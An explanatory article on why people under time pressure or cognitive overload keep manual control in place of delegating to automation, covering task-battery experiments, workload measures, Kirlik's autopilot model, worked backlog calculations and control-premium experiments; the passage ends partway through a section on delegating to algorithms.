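# Cognitive overload and the reluctance to hand control to automation under time pressure

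## What it means to hand over control when overloaded

Cognitive overload occurs when tasks demand more attention or time than a person has, so their performance falls. Automation can relieve it by taking over part of the work. Researchers call this a handover, a term they also use when the machine returns a task to the person. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, have described operators who keep working by hand even when sharing the job with an automated system would produce a better result. How common this is, and how often it is a mistake, remain open to dispute.

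The Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a widely used laboratory task, illustrates the choice clearly. Comstock and Arnegard of NASA introduced it in 1992, and several laboratories have since built their own versions. *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* (Vogl, McCurry and colleagues, 2024) describes the US Army's version, in which one person at a screen does four jobs at once. Four lights come on at intervals, and the person puts each out by pressing the matching button. A circle drifts about a grid, and the person steers it back into a central square with a joystick. A recorded voice dictates a radio, a channel and a frequency, which the person sets. Two large fuel tanks drain steadily, and the person has to hold both at 2,000 units by switching eight pumps, some of which occasionally fail.

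Imagine a participant who is falling behind. Lights stay on until they time out, one tank is nearly empty, and the voice is dictating another frequency. One switch would automate the steering. The participant leaves it off and keeps a hand on the joystick. (What such a switch can cover depends on the version: the 1992 program could automate the steering and the fuel, NASA's 2011 revision only the steering, and a later one, OpenMATB, all four jobs.)

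Calling this a reluctance to hand over control implies that the person is overloaded, that they keep control, and that handing over would have improved the result. Each claim needs its own evidence. An empty tank does not prove overload, because someone with attention to spare may have a poor pumping strategy. The switch position shows who had control, but not why. Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, list three ways of ending up with the wrong setting. A person may not notice that automation is available, may misjudge how well either option would do, or may knowingly pick the option with the worse expected outcome. The last is an error only if the person cares about nothing but the outcome. The hardest claim to support is that handing over would have helped, because it requires comparing what happened with what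 would have happened under automation.

### Benchmarks for a better result

The simplest comparison is between the person and the automation alone. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes experiments that make this comparison. Students looked at about 200 slides of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present. After each decision they saw an automated detector's verdict. The experimenters then offered $0.50 in cafeteria coupons for every correct decision in ten randomly chosen trials, and each student chose whether to be paid for their own decisions or the detector's. Among students who had learned that the detector was far more accurate than they were, 81% chose their own. Automation alone is a fair benchmark here because students who chose the detector handed over the decisions entirely and had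 nothing to supervise. But the students had only one task, so the result shows a preference for one's own judgement and is not evidence about overload.

The same benchmark can mislead when a person has several tasks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the four jobs in the task battery earns up to 100 points, and that an overloaded participant working entirely by hand scores 70 on the lights, 60 on the radio, 60 on the steering and 70 on the fuel, for a total of 260. The automation scores 80 on the steering. If it needs no supervision, the freed attention might raise the lights, radio and fuel scores to 80, 70 and 80, bringing the total to 310. If the participant has to keep checking it, those scores might fall to 60, 50 and 60, and the total would be 250, lower than without automation even though the automation steers better than the participant. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation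 Effects* (2025), a review, cites studies in which working with automation at first imposed more mental workload than working without it.

The comparison can also be wrong in the other direction. The same participant might steer at 90 with nothing else to do, better than the machine, and still do well to hand over the steering when three other jobs are waiting. The choice depends on how much the person could score by attending to those jobs instead. The machine that performs best alone also doesn't necessarily make the best team. Dzindolet and colleagues cite a 1985 analysis by Sorkin and Woods of a monitoring task, in which the detection setting that worked best for the aid alone did not work best for the aid and the person together.

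In principle, the right standard is the best division of work. Let J(d) be the expected joint result when the person hands over a set of tasks d, and let d* be the set for which J is highest. Under-delegation means handing over less than d*, and the resulting loss is J(d*) − J(d). This definition is hard to apply because researchers need to know, or model, the result of every division, including those that nobody chose. They need a common scale for outcomes as different as a missed radio call and an empty tank. They also have to judge the choice by what the person could have expected at the time, rather than by what turned out best, and count the effort of the handover itself.

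The National Academies' review *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes the lumberjack effect, in which more automation improves results when all goes well but increases dependence and can make results worse when something fails. An experiment whose automation never fails will therefore overestimate d* for most real settings. According to Vogl and colleagues, OpenMATB does not let experimenters vary the reliability of its automation.

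A more modest benchmark is the person's own score with more automation. In a study by Wahn and colleagues (2023), *Offloading under cognitive load*, participants followed moving targets on a screen, alone or with a computer partner, and decided for themselves how many to track. They took on 3.4 targets on average when alone and 2.4 with the partner, and their accuracy rose. This comparison doesn't require guessing the ideal division of work, and it shows that people will give up part of a demanding task. It doesn't show whether giving up a second target would have helped more. The participants' accuracy also covers only the targets they kept, while the pair's accuracy depends on how well the computer tracked the rest. And when the same people work first with less automation and then with more, the effects of practice or fatigue can be mistaken for an effect of the handover.

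### Workload, overload and time pressure

Evidence of overload starts with workload, which has no agreed definition. Hart and Staveland (1988), in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, treated it as the burden on a person of reaching a given level of performance. They distinguished the workload a task imposes from the workload a person experiences. People who consider their workload excessive may shed tasks or rush even when the demands are objectively low. Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Human Mental Workload*, surveyed 68 definitions and found that nearly all of them relate demands to a person's resources but do not consider overload, in which demands exceed those resources.

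Researchers measure workload through ratings, performance and bodily signs. The best-known rating scale is Hart and Staveland's NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, on which people separately rate mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand, effort, frustration and their own performance. In the original procedure, they also compare the six scales in all 15 possible pairs and pick the one in each pair that contributes more to the workload. A scale's weight w is the number of times it is picked. The overall score is the sum of w × r over the six scales, divided by 15, where r is the rating. Many researchers skip the weights and take a plain average. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, reviewed 550 studies and found that comparisons of the plain and weighted versions gave conflicting results.

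The index is still widely used. Nearly 10% of the 2024 papers at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, used it, according to *Synthetic TLX* (2026). People usually fill it in from memory after the task, so it is a poor guide to their workload at the moment they might have handed something over. In the Army's task battery, people instead give a single rating from 1 to 10 at set intervals during the task, with a tone and ten seconds to respond. This records workload as it happens, but adds another demand on somebody who may already be behind. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) also reports the criticism that a single total can hide which factor produced the workload.

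Workload ratings can fall when the imposed load rises. In *When Context Dominates*, a 2026 experiment on drivers' readiness to take back control, some participants did an extra n-back task, which requires them to keep recent items in memory and compare new ones with them. Participants rated mental demand 1.26 points lower with this task than without it, and effort 1.32 points lower.

*Dual Frequency Head Maps* points out that people work harder as demands rise, which keeps their performance steady for a time. A steady score can therefore hide that a person is close to the limit. Researchers often add a small secondary task to measure how much capacity is left, but it can disturb the main work. Heart rate, breathing, pupil size and the brain's electrical activity can be measured continuously, but they also respond to physical effort, lighting and emotion. Longo and colleagues note that pupil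 size stops responding once overload has set in, which is when a measure of overload is needed. They also judge that methods based on brain signals still transfer badly from one task to another. In a study of people operating a robot remotely, performance indicated workload better than bodily signs did (*Performance metrics outperform physiological indicators in robotic teleoperation workload assessment*).

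No agreed threshold separates high workload from overload. Hart wrote in 2006 that a "redline" usable across tasks was still a long way off. A high workload rating alone is therefore weak evidence of overload. The evidence is much stronger when performance falls as the experimenter adds demands and recovers when the experimenter removes them.

Time pressure is distinct from overload. It means that a person has less time for a task or decision than they would otherwise use. It can cause overload, and it is one of the six sources of workload rated in the NASA index. But a person with five seconds to make an easy choice is under time pressure without being overloaded, and having to keep too many figures in mind can overload someone who has no deadline. Two tasks that both need the eyes may also interfere with each other where a visual and a spoken task would not. An experiment that only shortens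 a deadline therefore tests the effect of the deadline, and separate evidence is needed to show whether the participants were overloaded.

### Delegation, compliance and reliance

Keeping control can likewise mean several things. Delegation is a handover the person starts unprompted, by flipping the switch. Compliance is doing what the automation recommends, which includes accepting its prompt to take over the steering. Reliance is leaving a task to the automation, and researchers often measure it as the share of time the automation is on. The same person can score differently on each. For example, someone who never touches the switch but accepts a prompt in the first minute has delegated nothing, has complied fully, and may show reliance close to 100%.

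A high share of time under automation can also result from very few decisions. Dzindolet and colleagues describe experiments by Lee and Moray in which participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant and could operate each of its three subsystems by hand or automatically. Once participants had chosen a setting, they rarely changed it during that session, even after a failure.

*Assistant or Actor?* (2026) summarises work by Adam and colleagues suggesting that people feel more in control and more satisfied when they start the delegation themselves, and that they may resist when the system starts it. However, authors do not use "delegation" consistently. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses it for a choice between relying on an AI system's output and acting independently, which is closer to compliance in the sense given above.

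Automation also differs in who sets its level. The person sets it in adaptable automation, while in adaptive automation the system does, for example when it estimates that the person is overloaded. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US nuclear regulator, lists poor task performance and high workload as typical triggers. Some systems respond to the situation instead. For example, the US Air Force has fitted fighter aircraft with a system that takes over the controls when it detects an imminent collision with the ground.

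Adaptable automation has a weakness under overload, since setting the level of automation is itself a task. The National Academies note that operators may become too busy to do it. People may also fail to recognise that they need help. *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support* (2022) cites evidence that they are overconfident and inaccurate about their own performance and workload. Yet a 2021 review by Calhoun, which the National Academies summarise, found that adaptable automation generally did better on workload, performance and preference when compared directly with automation in which the system sets the level. Calhoun warned that the studies were few. On this evidence, the theoretical weakness of adaptable automation does not justify assuming that the system should decide.

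### Too little use and too much

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley proposed the terms that most later work has adopted. "Use" means operators voluntarily turning automation on or off. "Misuse" means relying on it too much, which can lead to poor monitoring and biased decisions. "Disuse" means neglecting or underusing it. "Abuse" means designers and managers automating functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, which can encourage both misuse and disuse.

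They named false alarms as a common cause of disuse, often because designers ignore how rare the fault is. If a fault is present in 1 check out of 1,000, an alarm that catches every fault and sounds wrongly in 1% of the other checks will give about ten false alarms for each true one. An operator then has reason to ignore the alarm, even if catching the one real fault is worth responding to all the false alarms.

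*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes real cases of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit, so using the automation more would have helped them, though it would not have helped the ship's crew.

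Telling misuse of automation from disuse requires a benchmark. In a version of the soldier experiment in which students saw the detector's result before deciding, their probability of error was 0.27 when the detector was wrong and 0.13 when it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues interpreted the difference as misuse. But a person who sensibly follows a good detector will also make most of their errors when the detector is wrong, so the difference alone doesn't show that the students relied on it too much. Similarly, identifying under-delegation, a form of disuse, requires an estimate of what more automation would have achieved, not just evidence that someone left it off.

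That estimate is difficult for the operator too. Transparency is the degree to which an automated system shows its state, the reasons for its actions and its predictions. This information may help the operator judge whether to hand over a task and how closely to check the result, but reading it uses some of their already limited attention.

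## When the effort of handing over makes keeping control sensible

Handing over a task takes time and attention. The operator has to decide whether to use the automation, set it up, check what it does and eventually switch it off. This extra work hardly matters when the operator has time to spare, but an operator who is already behind has to leave other tasks undone to do it. Keeping control may then give the better result, even when the automation is good at the task.

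### Kirlik's model of an unused autopilot

Kirlik (1991), in *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction*, worked out when the effort of handing over control makes it sensible to keep it. The report, which became a journal article in 1993, concerns "task-offload aids", such as autopilots, that a person can switch on to do one job while they attend to another.

This idea came from an experiment that did not go as its designers expected. In a 30-minute simulation, participants flew a scout helicopter over partly forested country to find cargo and enemy craft, while also typing commands to four other helicopters. To use the scout's autopilot, they marked a destination on a map with a cursor and pressed a button. The autopilot steered around the trees, but it flew at no more than 75% of the top manual speed and burned more fuel. If nobody was steering, the scout coasted to a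 stop.

The designers expected a person working alone to fly by hand, engage the autopilot before each bout of typing, and take over again afterwards. None of the five people who worked alone did this. Two used the autopilot almost all the time and one flew almost entirely by hand. The other two used both, but were no more likely to have the autopilot on while typing than at other times.

This may be because engaging the autopilot took 5 to 10 seconds, while a typing session lasted only 5 to 15 seconds. Some of the typing was urgent, and delaying it raised the chance of losing a helicopter for the rest of the mission.

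Kirlik's model has six parameters. Three describe the task: the length of a typing session, the time between sessions, and the points lost for each second a session is delayed (P). The other three describe the aid: the time it takes to engage, the time it takes to disengage, and how well the person flies compared with it (M). The autopilot earns 1 point for every second it flies, including while the person types. The person earns M points per second when flying by hand and nothing while typing, so M = 1.4 means they fly 40% better than the autopilot. Kirlik set the average typing session at 10 seconds, the average gap between sessions at 40 seconds and the time to disengage at 1 second, then varied the time to engage, M and P.

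Mathematically, this is a Markov decision process, in which the best action depends only on the current state. There are four states, because the autopilot is either on or off and typing is either needed or not. Kirlik used an algorithm to find the actions that earn the most over the long run. Four strategies came out best under different conditions:

- Always use the autopilot. This earns 1 point per second.
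- Always fly by hand. This earns 0.8M, because the person flies for 40 seconds out of every 50.
- Fly by hand until the first typing session, then leave the autopilot on. In the long run this also earns 1 point per second.
- Switch to the autopilot for each typing session and back again afterwards, as the designers intended.

The return from switching follows from the same payoffs. If engaging takes E seconds, an average cycle has 40 seconds of flying by hand, E seconds of engaging, 10 seconds of typing and 1 second of disengaging. Switching therefore earns

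(40M + 10 − PE) / (51 + E)

points per second. This is more than the 0.8M from always flying by hand only if

E < (10 − 0.8M) / (0.8M + P).

For a pilot who flies 40% better than the autopilot, the limit is about 7.9 seconds when delay carries no penalty, 2.8 seconds when P is 2, and 1.5 seconds when P is 5. Engaging the real autopilot took about 8 seconds. Such a pilot would therefore have gained nothing by switching even if none of the typing had been urgent, and would have lost heavily when it was urgent.

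The model shows that leaving the autopilot off can be sensible, but it does not show that each participant chose well. Kirlik built it after seeing the results, did not measure M for each person, and could not estimate P precisely. If typing was urgent enough to rule out switching, the person who flew by hand should have left the autopilot on unless they flew at least 25% better than it did. The two people who used the autopilot almost all the time were not reluctant to give up control, but all five participants avoided switching back and forth as the typing required.

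Kirlik cites a similar case from an earlier flight simulation. In Berg and Sheridan's *The Impact of Physical and Mental Tasks on Pilot Mental Workload*, seven instrument-rated pilots flew four scenarios with different amounts of physical and mental work. According to Kirlik, the pilots were reluctant to use the autopilot because the benefit did not justify the time and effort of engaging it.

The system may perform worse than it could even when keeping control is the operator's best choice. With M at 1.4 and no penalty for delay, Kirlik calculates that the best strategy earns 1.3 points per second if the autopilot takes one second to engage. If it takes more than seven seconds, the best strategy is to fly by hand, which earns 1.1 points per second, about 15% less. The operator can't recover that loss by choosing differently, but a designer can by making the autopilot engage faster.

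### The effort of deciding

In Kirlik's model, the burden of using an aid begins when the operator starts to engage it. Parasuraman and Riley drew attention to an earlier burden, the effort of working out whether and how to use an aid, which they called cognitive overhead. This effort can deter people from using an aid that would help. An operator who considers the aid but carries on by hand has lost the time spent deciding and gets no help in return.

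Dzindolet and colleagues point out that if switching takes a lot of effort, people who start by hand may stay with manual control too long, and people who start with the automation on may leave it on too long. Three of Kirlik's five participants stayed almost entirely in one mode. Sticking to one mode would have spared them a decision before every typing session, though it isn't possible to tell from Kirlik's data whether that was their reason.

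### A worked example of a growing backlog

An invented example shows how these demands on the operator build up. An item of work arrives every 5 seconds and takes 6 seconds to deal with by hand. In a minute 12 items arrive and the operator finishes 10, so the backlog grows by 2. With automation doing most of the work, the operator would need only to check each item, which takes 2 seconds, but setting up the automation takes 10 seconds, during which the operator can do nothing else. For simplicity, the work is a continuous flow and there is no backlog at the start.

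By second 10, two items have arrived. An operator working by hand has finished 10/6, or about 1.7, and has a backlog of 0.3. An operator who has spent the time setting up the automation has finished none and has a backlog of 2, but from then on finishes an item every 2 seconds. By second 15, three items have arrived and both operators have finished 2.5, so each has a backlog of 0.5. The first has worked for 15 seconds at 6 seconds per item, and the second has checked for 5 seconds at 2 seconds per item. After that, the operator who handed over is ahead, and clears the backlog by about second 17.

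Suppose the operator must also spend 10 seconds reading an explanation of the automation before using it. Checking begins at second 20, when four items are waiting. The backlogs become equal at second 30, when six items have arrived and each operator has finished five.

| Time | Backlog by hand | Backlog with handover | Backlog with explanation, then handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
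| 15 s | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 20 s | 0.7 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 30 s | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 60 s | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |

In general, let an item take h seconds by hand and k seconds to check, and let S be the total time spent before checking can begin. After t seconds the operator has finished t/h items by hand, or (t − S)/k after handing over. The same number of items has arrived either way, so the backlogs are equal when t/h = (t − S)/k, which gives

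t = hS / (h − k).

With h = 6 and k = 2, every extra second of preparation delays the break-even point by 1.5 seconds. Slower checking also delays it. If checking took 5 seconds per item, the break-even point without an explanation would come at 60 seconds. If it took 6 seconds, handing over would never save time.

The formula does not include the rate at which items arrive, so a heavier load does not bring the break-even point forward as long as the operator is too busy to keep up by hand. If items arrived every 4 seconds instead of every 5, the break-even point would still fall at second 15. However, both the benefit and the drawback of handing over would be larger. Handing over would save 5 items of backlog after a minute instead of 2, but 2.5 items instead of 2 would be waiting when the set-up finished. This may partly explain a puzzle that Parasuraman and Riley describe: operators cite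 high workload as a reason to use automation, yet making a laboratory task harder often fails to change how much people use it.

Setting up the automation disrupts work much less before the overload begins. If items arrive every 8 seconds, an operator working by hand is free a quarter of the time. They could fit the 10 seconds of set-up into 40 seconds of ordinary work without creating a backlog, provided they can do it in short stages. But before the overload, they have little reason to think they need the automation.

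An operator who looks only ten seconds ahead will keep working by hand, because after ten seconds the backlog is 0.3 items that way and 2 items after a handover. This may be the right decision if the burst of work is about to end. If the load continues, 20 items are waiting after ten minutes, and the operator will still refuse to hand over because doing so would make the backlog larger ten seconds later. A single earlier handover would have prevented this backlog.

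Software users have a similar habit, which Carroll and Rosson described in 1987 as the "paradox of the active user". *Should Computers Be Easy To Use?* (2023) treats their work as pioneering. According to Laws of UX's *Paradox of the Active User*, people skip reading that would save them time in the long run because they want to get on with their immediate task. Skipping it is a mistake only if the task lasts long enough for the reading to save more time than it takes.

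The break-even point also depends on the goal. If the goal is to minimise the total time items spend waiting, handing over has to make up for the long queue during set-up, so it is better only after about 32 seconds, or 63 with the explanation. If items expire, as the lights do in the task battery, some may be lost before the automation starts. Kirlik's P represents this kind of loss, and even a modest P sharply reduced the engagement time at which switching was worthwhile.

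Without set-up effort, time pressure can have the opposite effect. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, model a worker who chooses whether to give a task to an AI system and how hard to check the result. In their main illustration, the worker succeeds 75% of the time alone and the AI 65%, and handing over the task takes no effort. They then limit the worker's time or attention. Some workers who would have done the task by hand now lack the capacity to do so, and because they are also poor at finding the AI's errors, they hand it over without checking the result. An overloaded person may therefore hand over too much when automation starts instantly and checking is optional, even if that person would hand over too little when starting it is slow.

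### Checking, and when an explanation is worth reading

In the backlog example, the checking time is fixed, so once the automation is running, the operator can handle at most three times as many items as by hand (6/2), however fast the machine works. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) gives a general form of this limit. If a task takes H minutes unaided, and the person spends P minutes specifying it for an AI system, L minutes waiting and V minutes checking, the work can be at most H/(P + L + V) times faster. Any repairs reduce the gain further.

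Review can use up most of the apparent gain in speed from using a model. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's comparison of AI models with human professionals, shows that the benefit shrinks once the time for reviewing and redoing the model's work is included. By Lijo's calculation from its figures, an expert needs 404 minutes for an average task, while GPT-5 needs about 4.5 minutes to produce a draft and the expert 109 minutes to review it. The model is about 90 times faster than the expert, but the two together are at most 3.6 times faster, and only 1.12 times faster if the expert has to redo every unsatisfactory draft from scratch. These speedups come from a formula, not from timing people as they worked with the model.

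People also choose how much to check. In Lijo's model, checking is a search that takes an average of κ minutes to find an error, if there is one. An error the person finds takes R minutes to repair, and one they miss takes up c minutes later. Checking is then worthwhile only if the share of faulty drafts is above κ/(c − R). With κ at 5, R at 10 and c at 600, that threshold is about 0.85%.

An overloaded worker may be tempted to check less than this implies, because checking less saves time immediately, while the harm from missed errors comes later and often falls on someone else. Lijo calculates that a worker who believes errors are ten times rarer than they are can spend about 12 fewer minutes on each task but lose 33.5 minutes overall once the missed errors are counted. Lijo tested the link between misplaced trust and reduced checking only on AI reviewers, so the size of the effect in people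 is unknown.

An explanation that takes r seconds to read adds r to the time before checking begins. To be worth it, the explanation has to save time later. Suppose the operator reads it once and then handles n items with the automation. Without it, each item takes k seconds to check, an error slips through with probability p, and each such error costs L seconds. With it, the checking time is k′ and the probability is p′. The explanation pays for itself if

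r < n[(k − k′) + (p − p′)L].

If an explanation neither shortens checking nor prevents errors, the right-hand side is zero, and reading it only loses time, however interesting or reassuring it may be. In the example, a 10-second explanation that cuts checking from 2 seconds to 1.5 saves as much time as it takes to read after 20 items, which arrive over 100 seconds. If instead it prevents one error in every 100 items, and each error wastes 60 seconds, it makes up the reading time after about 17 items. The errors it prevents can include handing over a task that the automation cannot do.

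An explanation the operator has to read for every item must meet a stricter condition, r < (k − k′) + (p − p′)L, because the effort of reading it is no longer spread over many items. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) gives a similar account of why explanations often fail to stop people relying too much on AI. In this account, people check the AI's answer when the benefit is worth the effort. An explanation as hard to work through as the task itself doesn't reduce that effort, so it shouldn't change their behaviour. Likewise, in Lijo's model, an explanation that halved the time needed to find an error would halve the error rate at which checking becomes worthwhile, and a well-informed worker would let fewer errors through.

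Even an explanation that saves more time than it takes to read may do so too late to help during a burst of work. In the backlog example, if the 10-second explanation removed the need for checking altogether, the break-even point would still be at second 20, compared with second 15 without the explanation. Once the automation has cleared the backlog, the operator is busy for only 2 seconds in every 5, so quicker checking just gives them more free time, which is useful only if they have other work to do. Reading the explanation before the busy period starts would avoid most of the problem.

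### Where these costs cannot be the reason

The effort of setting up, deciding, checking and reading can explain why people keep control even if they don't enjoy it. It can't explain cases in which handing over takes almost no effort. Dzindolet and colleagues describe soldier-detection work in which 81% of students chose their own decisions over those of a detector they knew to be far more accurate. Choosing the detector required no set-up or checking, and students had to decide whether to use it even if they kept their own decisions. In a related study by Moes and colleagues, 67% chose their own decisions after learning that the aid had made half as many errors as they had.

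The students' written reasons suggest several causes. In one experiment, 23% said they trusted the detector less than themselves. In another, students learned that they and their aid had made about the same number of errors, and 71% said choosing the aid would not have earned them more. That is a good reason for indifference but doesn't explain why they preferred their own decisions. Some felt they ought to be paid for their own work. Nine of those with an automated aid (about 17%) gave this kind of reason, compared with 24 of those who believed their aid was another person (about 44%).

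Some of this behaviour comes from mistaken beliefs, one of the causes that Beck and colleagues list. Dzindolet and colleagues report that fewer students rejected the detector when they were given feedback on its superior performance, which would be hard to explain if students cared only about keeping control. But most still rejected it even with this feedback, so something else was probably involved, perhaps a control premium (the earnings a person gives up to decide for themselves). People also sometimes hand over control when doing so is easy. Wahn's participants gave some of their tracking targets to a computer partner.

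An experiment could separate the effort of handing over from a preference for control by changing only the set-up time. Suppose participants do the invented task for one minute, know how well they and the automation perform, and earn more the smaller their backlog at the end. The break-even formula gives 60 seconds when set-up takes 40, so participants who care only about their earnings should hand over when set-up takes less than 40 seconds and keep control when it takes longer. Those who look only 15 seconds ahead should hand over only when it takes less than 10 seconds. Both groups should hand over when set-up is instant, so if people still keep control then, set-up time can't be the reason.

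A stronger test would start with the automation already running, so that taking back control would require 10 seconds and lead to a growing backlog. If the effort of switching is what holds people back, they should leave the automation on, whereas people who value control for its own sake should sometimes switch it off. The experimenter would also need to ask participants beforehand which option they expect to earn them more, because someone who wrongly thinks they can beat the automation would take back control too. Participants who switch the automation off even though they expect to earn less by hand would provide the clearest evidence that people prefer control.

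## Experiments on what people will pay to decide for themselves

Economists have measured what people give up to keep a decision, in experiments where handing it over takes almost no effort. Even then, people may keep control for reasons other than liking it. They may overrate their own ability or underrate the alternative. A cautious person may also keep the decision if doing so offers a small, fairly safe gain and handing it over offers a larger but less certain one.

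The control premium is what remains after allowing for these reasons. Suppose a person can win a prize V either way. They believe they will win with probability p if they decide and q if they hand over, and deciding is worth an extra c to them. They keep control when

pV + c > qV,

so at the point where they don't mind either way, c = (q − p)V. To measure c, an experimenter has to learn p and q as the person sees them, then find how far q must exceed p before the person hands over. Using the same prize for both options deals with risk, because anyone who prefers more money to less, however cautious, should pick the option with the better chance of winning.

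### Betting on one's own answers

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), in *The Control Premium*, applied this method to a quiz. Each participant, usually a University of Delaware student, would answer ten logic questions, and an anonymous partner would answer ten others. Participants first saw all 20 questions for 15 seconds each and estimated the chance that they, or their partner, would answer each one correctly.

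The experimenters used a payment rule that rewarded honest estimates. The computer drew a random percentage and compared it with the estimate for one question. If the estimate was higher, the participant won $20 if the answer to that question was correct. If the estimate was not higher, they entered a lottery that paid $20 with the drawn probability. Someone who believed the answer had a 60% chance of being correct but claimed 80% would, on a draw of 70%, get the 60% bet instead of the 70% lottery.

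Participants learned about the next stage only at this point. In it, they made ten choices between two bets. One bet paid $20 if they answered a specific question of their own correctly, and the other paid $20 if their partner answered a specific question correctly. The screen showed the two probabilities the participant had given earlier, but not the questions.

If participants had held accurate beliefs and cared only about money, they would have bet on themselves half the time. Their stated beliefs, which were somewhat overconfident, implied that they should do so in 56.3% of the 813 choices. They did so in 59.9%, so about a third of the excess over 50% reflects something other than overconfidence. That third was concentrated in choices where the two probabilities were within 10 points of each other. In those choices, participants bet on themselves 65.8% of the time, compared with the 53.8%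 their beliefs implied. When the gap was more than 20 points, they almost always took the better bet.

The gap is wider in the version of the paper published in 2014. *The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) gives the figures as 64.9% against 56.4%. In the 2012 version, 64.9% is the rate for a separate group of 22 people who saw the questions while choosing and never stated probabilities. Owens and colleagues suggest that the other participants were less willing to openly choose the worse bet because they could see their own estimates. If the published 64.9% comes from the separate group, the gap is between some people's choices and other people's beliefs, and part of it could be overconfidence that arises when people look at a question again.

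The researchers estimated the value of control from the choices of 84 participants whose data could be analysed individually. Of these, 69 behaved as if they had a fixed cutoff, betting on themselves unless their partner's chance was better by more than a certain amount. The average cutoff was 3.1 or 6.0 percentage points, depending on how the researchers treated people who never chose the worse bet. On a $20 prize, that is $0.62 or $1.19, or 8% to 15% of the $8.04 that participants could expect from a choice. Under the stricter calculation, which gives the lower average, 45 of the 69 would have given up nothing for control, 18 would have given up an average of $3.02, and six would have given up money to avoid depending on themselves.

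People may also bet on themselves because they know less about their partner and dislike betting on the unknown. Owens and colleagues tested this by telling some participants their partner's self-rated chance of success, how the partner had done on an earlier quiz and how many previous participants had got the question right. The results conflict, because among participants given all this information, the overall excess of bets on oneself fell to 0.4 percentage points but the average individual cutoff rose. A few participants who repeatedly bet against themselves account for much of the difference. The researchers conclude that a taste for control is distinct from a dislike of the unknown, but the evidence is thin because the best-informed group had only 26 people.

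### Pricing the right to decide

In most real handovers, the person also has to guess how well the other party will do the job. The experiment in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013) makes that guess irrelevant. One participant, the principal, starts with the right to run a project and can pass that right to another, the agent. Whoever runs the project chooses between two versions, one better for the principal and one better for the agent, and sets an effort level from 0 to 100. The effort level is the project's percentage chance of success, and the person running the project pays for the effort.

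The principal names the lowest effort at which she would delegate the project to the agent, without knowing what effort he has already chosen. If his effort meets her minimum, he runs the project, and otherwise she does. Her best minimum is the effort at which she would be equally happy delegating or keeping control, whatever effort she expects from him.

In one of the ten games, success earns the principal 220 points in her preferred version and 190 in the agent's. Failure earns her 100, and an effort of E costs E²/100 points. Suppose she would choose an effort of 60 if she kept control. That costs 36 points, so she has a 60% chance of 184 and a 40% chance of 64, an average of 136. If the agent takes over, he bears the cost, and she gets 190 or 100. At an effort of 40, she also averages 136. A principal interested only in average earnings would therefore require an effort of 40 before handing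 over control. If she requires 60, she gives up control only for a gamble worth 154 on average, and the extra 18 points are her control premium.

Principals may also care about risk or about what the agent earns, so average earnings are only a rough guide. In the second part of the experiment, each principal therefore priced both gambles from every game: the "control lottery" she would face if she kept the project, and the "delegation lottery" she would face if the agent just met her requirement. The price was the certainty equivalent, the sure amount she considered as good as the gamble. The 20 gambles appeared in random order, with no mention of projects or her earlier choices. Her attitude to risk affects both prices. She had already treated the two gambles as equally attractive when the control lottery came with control, so if she now prices the delegation lottery higher, the difference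 is what control was worth to her.

The 69 principals priced the delegation lotteries 16.7% higher on average, and 83% of them put a positive value on control. This premium for control appeared in all ten games and roughly doubled when the experimenters doubled all the payoffs. Neither loss aversion nor a belief that one's own involvement brings luck seems to explain it well. Principals who were more averse to losses did not have larger premiums, and 91% of all principals would pay nothing to be the one who rolled the dice that settled the outcome.

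The method depends on principals setting their requirement exactly where they are indifferent. Principals who set it too high out of caution or confusion will appear to value control even if they don't. Bartling and colleagues tried to prevent this by showing principals both gambles side by side and letting them revise their choices.

They also found that principals valued control more when their interests were closer to the agent's. If principals had wanted control because they distrusted a self-interested agent, they should have valued it less as those interests converged. This matters for automation, which usually has no interests of its own to pursue at the operator's expense.

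An earlier experiment from the same group suggests that people dislike being overruled in particular. In *The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2012), principals delegated in only about 40% of the cases where doing so would have raised their expected income, although their beliefs about the agents were reasonable. Principals who had delegated, gathered information and then seen the agent disregard it were less likely to delegate in the next round than those who had learned nothing and earned the same. An operator might react the same way to automation that doesn't use what they know, but the experiment studied only people overruling people.

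### Paying to choose instead of an algorithm

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues replaced the human partner with a computer algorithm. They recruited 54 people and analysed the 50 who finished. Participants first chose between two coloured shapes in 120 trials and tried to work out which shapes were "better". There was no rule to find, and everyone was right half the time. In half of the trials a correct choice won £10, and in the other half a wrong choice lost £10.

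Participants then did another 120 trials in which they could let an algorithm choose for them. Each trial had a new algorithm, and the screen showed its accuracy and fee. In the trials with gains, a participant's own choice was worth £5 on average, so they were better off delegating only if the algorithm's choice would be worth more than £5 after the fee. This was the case in half the trials.

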